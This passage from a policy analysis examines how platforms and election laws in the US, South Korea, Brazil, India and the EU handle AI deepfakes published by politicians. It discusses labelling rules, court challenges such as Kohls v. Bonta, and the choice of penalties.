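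The Board called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Its nine recommendations across the two cases included showing high-risk posts to fewer people and adding a warning screen that viewers must click through. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, wants a lower threshold, with a label on any post that could reasonably mislead a significant part of the public. That threshold would probably have covered Magyar's video, but it wouldn't cover the image of Trump as pope.

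No poster in the six cases was an identified officeholder or candidate. The Board has not yet decided how Meta should treat a deepfake that a politician publishes about an opponent.

### How often platforms act on politicians' posts

Nobody appears to have published a systematic record of which politicians' AI posts received a label or note, or how soon. The best evidence is indirect and comes from Gueorguieva and colleagues, who found no platform label on any of the flagged candidate images they checked on X. However, some of those images were probably real, and all were posted before X's new label came into wide use.

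Labels also depend on technology that doesn't work reliably even within one company. The Oversight Board cites a study in which only some of the images and videos made with Meta's own AI tools carried provenance records and received proper labels. The Board also called the failure to label every copy of the Kurdish audio "incoherent and unjustifiable" (quoted in Combs, 2025).

Anyone can download the Community Notes data that Drolsbach and Pröllochs used. Researchers could use it to find politicians' posts that received notes and measure how long each note took to appear. They would also need a list of AI posts that never got a note, because the posts with visible notes show only the cases where the system worked.

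### When the owner is a politician or an ally

Trump founded the company that owns Truth Social and is its largest shareholder. No written rule would do much to restrain him there, because the people who enforce the rules work for his company. The fake "medbeds" video disappeared from his account because he deleted it.

Other platforms can still act on copies of Truth Social posts. Far more Americans get news from X than from Truth Social, and supporters, critics and reporters all repost what Trump publishes. If Facebook and X labelled every copy of a realistic fake, as the Board wanted for the Kurdish audio, most viewers could see a label even if Truth Social did nothing.

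X presents a different problem because its owner, Elon Musk, has shared fakes such as the "migrant mob" image and the E! News video. X's exception covers officials, candidates and parties, so an owner who is none of these should face the same rules as everyone else. But his own employees would have to penalise him, and X has no outside board that can overrule them. Community Notes are a partial answer because users write and rate them, though the owner can change how the system works.

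An owner with political allies could also enforce the rules too strictly against the other side. A vague ban on "widespread confusion" makes it easy for him to remove an opponent's satire and leave up an ally's. Both dangers are reasons for narrow rules and published decisions.

### Leaving posts up without promoting them

The best argument for leaving politicians' posts up is that voters need to see how their leaders behave. People can't judge a government for faking an arrest photograph if the platform has deleted it. Suspending an account keeps even more from voters. Winstanley and Kaplan found that in one month, Trump's Truth Social feed mixed AI videos with announcements of military strikes, tariffs and appointments. If he used another platform the same way, a suspension for the videos would also cut off the announcements.

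Private companies also have reasons to avoid confronting a president. YouTube suspended Trump after the attack on the Capitol in 2021, and he sued. In September 2025 he celebrated the settlement by posting what seemed to be an AI-generated image. A company that has settled such a lawsuit may enforce its rules only against politicians who are unlikely to win power.

These arguments support leaving a post up, but they don't justify recommending it to strangers or exempting it from fact-checks. The fact-checking exemption is especially hard to defend, because a rating leaves the post visible and tells voters more about it. Meta might reply that rating a post "false" also reduces its distribution, which would give fact-checkers power over a candidate's reach during an election. It could solve that by letting fact-checkers rate politicians' posts without automatically reducing their distribution.

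For realistic fakes, X's notice is a reasonable model. The post stays available with a public notice that it broke a rule, and the algorithm stops spreading it. Secretly reducing the post's reach would be much worse, since neither the politician nor the public could contest it. Followers can still see a post with a notice and journalists can still report on it, so a president would still have a large audience.

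Platforms could also review politicians' posts much more thoroughly than everyone else's. The candidates in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study posted about 104,000 images on X, which would be about 570 a day even if they had posted them all in one six-month campaign. Chen and colleagues' sample of election posts from all users contained around 27,000 images a day. A small team could check every image from a known list of candidates, though adding video and other countries would require a larger team.

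Penalties could also account for audience size. Deleting a post does little to penalize a politician who has already reached five million people with it. If a platform instead stopped recommending an account for a week after repeated deceptive fakes, the accounts that get the most views from recommendations would lose the most. Satire would need protection, and politicians would need a quick appeal, because a mistaken restriction just before an election could do more harm than a fake.

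The argument that voters have a right to see a politician's post is weakest for paid ads, because a platform can refuse to run an ad and still keep it in a public archive. Meta already reserves the right to reject ads with high-risk manipulated media. It could apply that rule to candidates first and close the gap that lets an ad run until election day if it has had one early impression.

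## Election law that binds candidates and parties

A platform can restrict an account, but a court can fine a candidate, order an ad off the air or, in a few places, strip a politician of elected office. Courts need to know whom to summon, so the law should work much better against politicians than against trolls. Many legislatures have passed laws on AI-generated election material, but these laws have been hard to use against candidates.

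### No federal rule, and about 30 state laws

No federal law specifically regulated AI-generated political ads during the 2026 midterms, as Solender noted two weeks before the vote. Members of Congress have proposed several such laws, including the Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act, which would have punished deceptive AI audio in paid political messages with up to two years in prison, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. The deepfake law that Congress passed, the Take It Down Act, covers intimate images posted without consent.

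The states have moved faster, but published counts of their laws differ. Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) cites the National Conference's June count of 31 states with such laws. Of these, 28 required disclosure and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) banned certain deepfakes even with a label. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) counts 29 states with laws in effect, because courts had permanently blocked those in California and Hawaii.

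Solender's October figures of four bans and 27 disclosure laws also total 31. The fourth ban is probably Oregon's, which MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists as a prohibition. But OPB's *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (2026) describes a law that only requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI, so three bans looks like the better count. Public Citizen's *Tracker* shows enacted laws in 33 states, but the one in Massachusetts expired in February 2025.

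Some of the most contested ads of 2026 ran in states with no such law. Both chambers of Georgia's legislature passed versions of a deepfake bill in 2025, but the bill failed in January 2026. That left the Senate Leadership Fund free to run its unlabelled ads about Jon Ossoff.

### What the laws leave out

Many of the laws apply only near an election. The most common window is 90 days, according to MultiState. Colorado's window is 60 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election, and Maryland's ban applies all year.

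Texas bans certain deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, the shortest window that MultiState mentions, and a violation is a Class A misdemeanour. Tuquero points out that organisations were already running AI ads months before the midterms. The Republican Senate committee published its video of a synthetic James Talarico in March, and Citizens for Sanity published one of a synthetic Talarico singing in June, both before the window for November's vote. Either video could still be online in October, but a prosecutor would have to argue that leaving it up counts as publishing it.

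Two arguments for a short ban window are that it restricts less speech and that the harm in Hameleers's experiment faded quickly. But many people vote early, and a campaign that starts showing a fake in September can repeat it until the ban begins.

Satire is the other main exemption. Some laws exempt it by name, and many cover only media that a reasonable person would take for real. Under that test, Trump could post an AI image of himself as the pope just before an election without labeling it. Most of the political deepfakes that Wack and colleagues sampled would probably be exempt too.

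Other limits concern the type of message. The Maine Ethics Commission's *Disclosure Statements for Misleading Candidate Images* (2026) applies the state's rule to paid communications, from television ads to campaign signs. A candidate's free post on X might not count. California has a separate disclosure law for political committees. Norton's *Regulation 18450.12. Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* gives the example of a mailer in which AI changes the candidate's smile too slightly to require a label.

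The White House's alteration of Nekima Levy Armstrong's face was far more serious than that, but election law would hardly apply to it because she was not a candidate and the picture was not a campaign ad. Official government accounts can post much political material without being subject to rules written for campaigns.

### Complaints against candidates

Oregon's law took effect before the 2024 election but was not tested until 2026. Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican candidate for Congress, posted unlabelled AI videos of Representative Janelle Bynum. In one, she hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. In another, which had more than 300,000 views on Facebook, she and Governor Tina Kotek menace children in a Satanic ritual, Bynum with claws and Kotek with glowing red eyes.

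Mary Doyle, a Democrat running in a different district, asked the state to investigate on 15 May. Lockwood lost his primary that month, and officials were still investigating in July. If they take him to court and win, a judge can fine him up to $10,000. He has a strong defence, because Oregon's law exempts satire and requires a label only on depictions that a reasonable person would believe. Disclosure laws can cover flattering pictures as well as attacks, and the state was also investigating a county candidate who may have used AI images of herself.

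In Texas, the Democratic state representative Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint in September against her opponent, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, over his campaign's AI ads, which showed her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, explains that the dispute is partly about when the state's 30-day ban begins. Goodwin argues that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting, not from election day, which would start the ban about two weeks sooner. The campaign took the ads down and called them "obvious parody".

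Elsewhere, candidates have sent lawyers' letters. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted a fake of his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, saying she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". When her attorneys told him to stop, he posted an AI video of a duck yelling "cease and desist". A Democratic challenger in North Carolina sent a similar letter to a state senator, but the state has no law on AI in campaign ads.

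None of these complaints had led to a penalty when reporters covered them. A deepfake ad of Colorado state senator Cathy Kipp has also led to a court case, which CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) presents as precedent-setting.

Some campaigns do comply. The Nevadan's *Nevada attempts to address deepfakes ahead of 2026 elections* (2026) describes an AI image from a county Republican party that shows the Democrat Aaron Ford looking baffled in front of closed oil refineries. The party put the required disclosure in the bottom right corner. One labelled image is weak evidence of general compliance, and Gueorguieva and colleagues found no clear overall change in candidates' AI use after state laws took effect.

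### California, Minnesota and Montana in court

The most detailed ruling against such a law is the order in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged California's AB 2839, which prohibited "materially deceptive" media about candidates, election officials and voting equipment.

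Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means available, and he found that this one did not. He identified several problems:

- **Viewpoint.** The law punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that helped one. A realistic video of a candidate rescuing a drowning child would have been legal.
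- **Speaker.** Candidates could post deceptive fakes of themselves if they added a disclaimer, while the law barred most other people from posting such material.
- **Plaintiffs.** Anyone who received a deceptive item could sue, even over a repost. Mendez wrote that this allowed "almost anyone to act as a censorship czar".

He also suggested narrower laws that might survive. The state could target false statements about when, where and how to vote, or speech that actually intimidates voters. It could also limit lawsuits to candidates who suffered actual harm from a false statement, as defamation law does. Limiting lawsuits this way suits cases where politicians attack each other, because both the victim and the publisher are easy to identify.

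California had argued that satirists needed only to add a disclaimer. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by Kohls's lawyers, the required text was too large to fit on his videos, and the judge found that it would "kill the joke". California has appealed.

Mendez also struck down AB 2655, which would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports. Kohls's lawyers say that ruling relied on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. If the ruling stands, states will struggle to make platforms police politicians and will have to pursue the politicians directly.

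Minnesota's ban is still in force. It applies to anyone who shares a realistic deepfake without the subject's consent, within set periods before an election, to hurt a candidate or influence the result. They must know, or have good reason to know, that it is a deepfake. The law is unusually well suited to politicians who repost, because they could not defend themselves by saying that somebody else made the deepfake. A politician who was honestly fooled might have a defence.

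Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who is challenging the Minnesota law, shared Elon Musk's post of the Harris parody without saying that it was a parody. The appeals court ruled on the challenge in February 2026, in a decision quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). It found that Kohls had no standing to sue because he had labelled his video as parody, so it was not a deepfake under the law. Franson's unlabelled repost arguably was one, but the court still refused to suspend the law for her because she had waited 16 months to sue over a statute she had voted for.

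The decision therefore leaves open whether the ban is constitutional. One of Minnesota's experts argued in a declaration that counter-speech could not keep up with deepfakes, but ChatGPT had invented some of the declaration's citations. The judge excluded it, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). Evidence on counter-speech matters because Mendez had faulted California for failing to show that fact-checking and Community Notes would not be enough.

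Disclosure laws are not necessarily safer from constitutional challenge than bans. Montana's law requires disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A political committee called Accountability in State Government had sent flyers with altered photographs of candidates, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices opened an investigation.

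The committee and its treasurer, the former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sued in May 2026. On 16 September a federal judge found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was too broad. The order protects only the two plaintiffs, so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). Bartel and the committee could run their general-election ads (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*).

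### South Korea, Brazil, India and the European Union

South Korea's election law, as amended in December 2023, forbids anyone to make or distribute realistic deepfakes for campaigning in the 90 days before an election, even with a label. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison. Because the ban covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, it avoids the bias that Mendez found in California's law. It also rules out some fairly harmless uses, such as the synthetic "AI Yoon" that answered voters' questions for Yoon Suk-yeol's presidential campaign in 2022.

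Brazil has threatened candidates with the most direct sanction. Rules that its electoral court adopted in February 2024 require a label on AI-made campaign material and ban deepfake audio and video, even if the person shown has agreed or does not exist. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the right to stand or, after the election, the office. The ban on depicting fictional people is unusual and would cover even a video like the one of two invented students that a Philippine senator shared. Breaches may be hard to prove, though. The OECD notes that detection tools frequently failed to identify the AI-generated political items that went viral in Brazil in early 2026.

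India's Election Commission has relied on instructions to parties. In May 2024 it told them to remove deepfakes from their accounts within three hours of learning about them. In October 2025 it also required labels to cover at least a tenth of the visible area of an AI image or video. The three-hour deadline is far faster than any of the American procedures, but meeting it depends on the party's cooperation. The Congress party's video of Narendra Modi's mother stayed up until a court ordered its removal.

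In the European Union, the AI Act requires anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and amendments to the Act that summer did not postpone it. Obvious satire needs only an unobtrusive disclosure, and private individuals acting in a personal capacity are exempt. The duty covers a party that makes a deepfake for its own campaign, but not a politician who reposts a stranger's video, because the politician has not used an AI system. Disclosure would also have done little for the people shown in the Spanish People's Party's false confessions, because they objected to the invented words. Spain's electoral board found that the party had met its transparency duties.

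### Choosing a design

| Design | Examples | Main advantage | Main weakness against politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Oregon, Nevada, EU | Restricts speech least | A labelled false confession can stay up |
| Prohibition | Minnesota, Texas, South Korea | Covers fakes that a label would not cure | Vulnerable in American courts; often limited to a short period |
| Right to sue | Montana, Virginia | The person harmed decides whether to act | Slow, and no help when the people shown are invented |
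| Loss of candidacy or office | Minnesota, Brazil | A rich campaign can't treat it as a cost | May overturn the voters' choice |

Disclosure is least useful when the false claim matters more than the footage. Stacy Garrity's ad disclosed its use of AI, but a viewer could accept that the Josh Shapiro in it was synthetic and still believe what he confessed. Disclosure still has some value, since labels seem to slightly reduce support for the attacker.

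A maximum fine of $10,000 might deter a county candidate, but it is trivial in a Senate race where advertisers spend millions. Loss of office would deter almost anyone, but Minnesota's forfeiture rule applies only to state and local candidates. Kohls's lawyers also object that forfeiture would subvert the will of the voters, which is a serious objection if a single careless repost could undo an election. Forfeiture is easier to justify for a candidate who knowingly keeps publishing a realistic fake after a court has ordered its removal.

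Who may bring a case matters as much as the penalty. Only the state can enforce Maryland's law, as *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* explains, so enforcement depends on officials who may be allies or rivals of the accused. California went to the other extreme and let any recipient of the material sue. Limiting lawsuits to the person depicted avoids both extremes, provided that a judge can hear the case within days.

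### Incumbents and the power to punish

The strongest reason to distrust these laws is that the politicians who write them are also the targets of the speech the laws restrict. Governor Gavin Newsom publicly denounced Kohls's video of Harris, his own party's presidential nominee, before signing the California bills. Less than a year later, his press office was posting AI parodies of Republicans. Lockwood, the Oregon candidate, accuses his opponents of trying to "weaponize" a law that Democrats passed to suppress protected speech, though the law had broad bipartisan support.

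A law can also discourage speech even if no one is convicted. Montana's commissioner said he would dismiss the candidates' complaints about the flyers, but the judge found the committee still had good reason to fear enforcement.

So far, though, most of the disputes Walker describes involve challengers complaining about incumbents' AI material, as in Texas, Wisconsin and North Carolina. Three cases picked by a reporter can't establish a pattern, and all three challengers were Democrats facing Republicans. But the cases do show that if states repealed these laws altogether, little-known challengers could lose their only quick remedy against a fake, which is going to court. Incumbents usually have a larger audience to whom they can respond.
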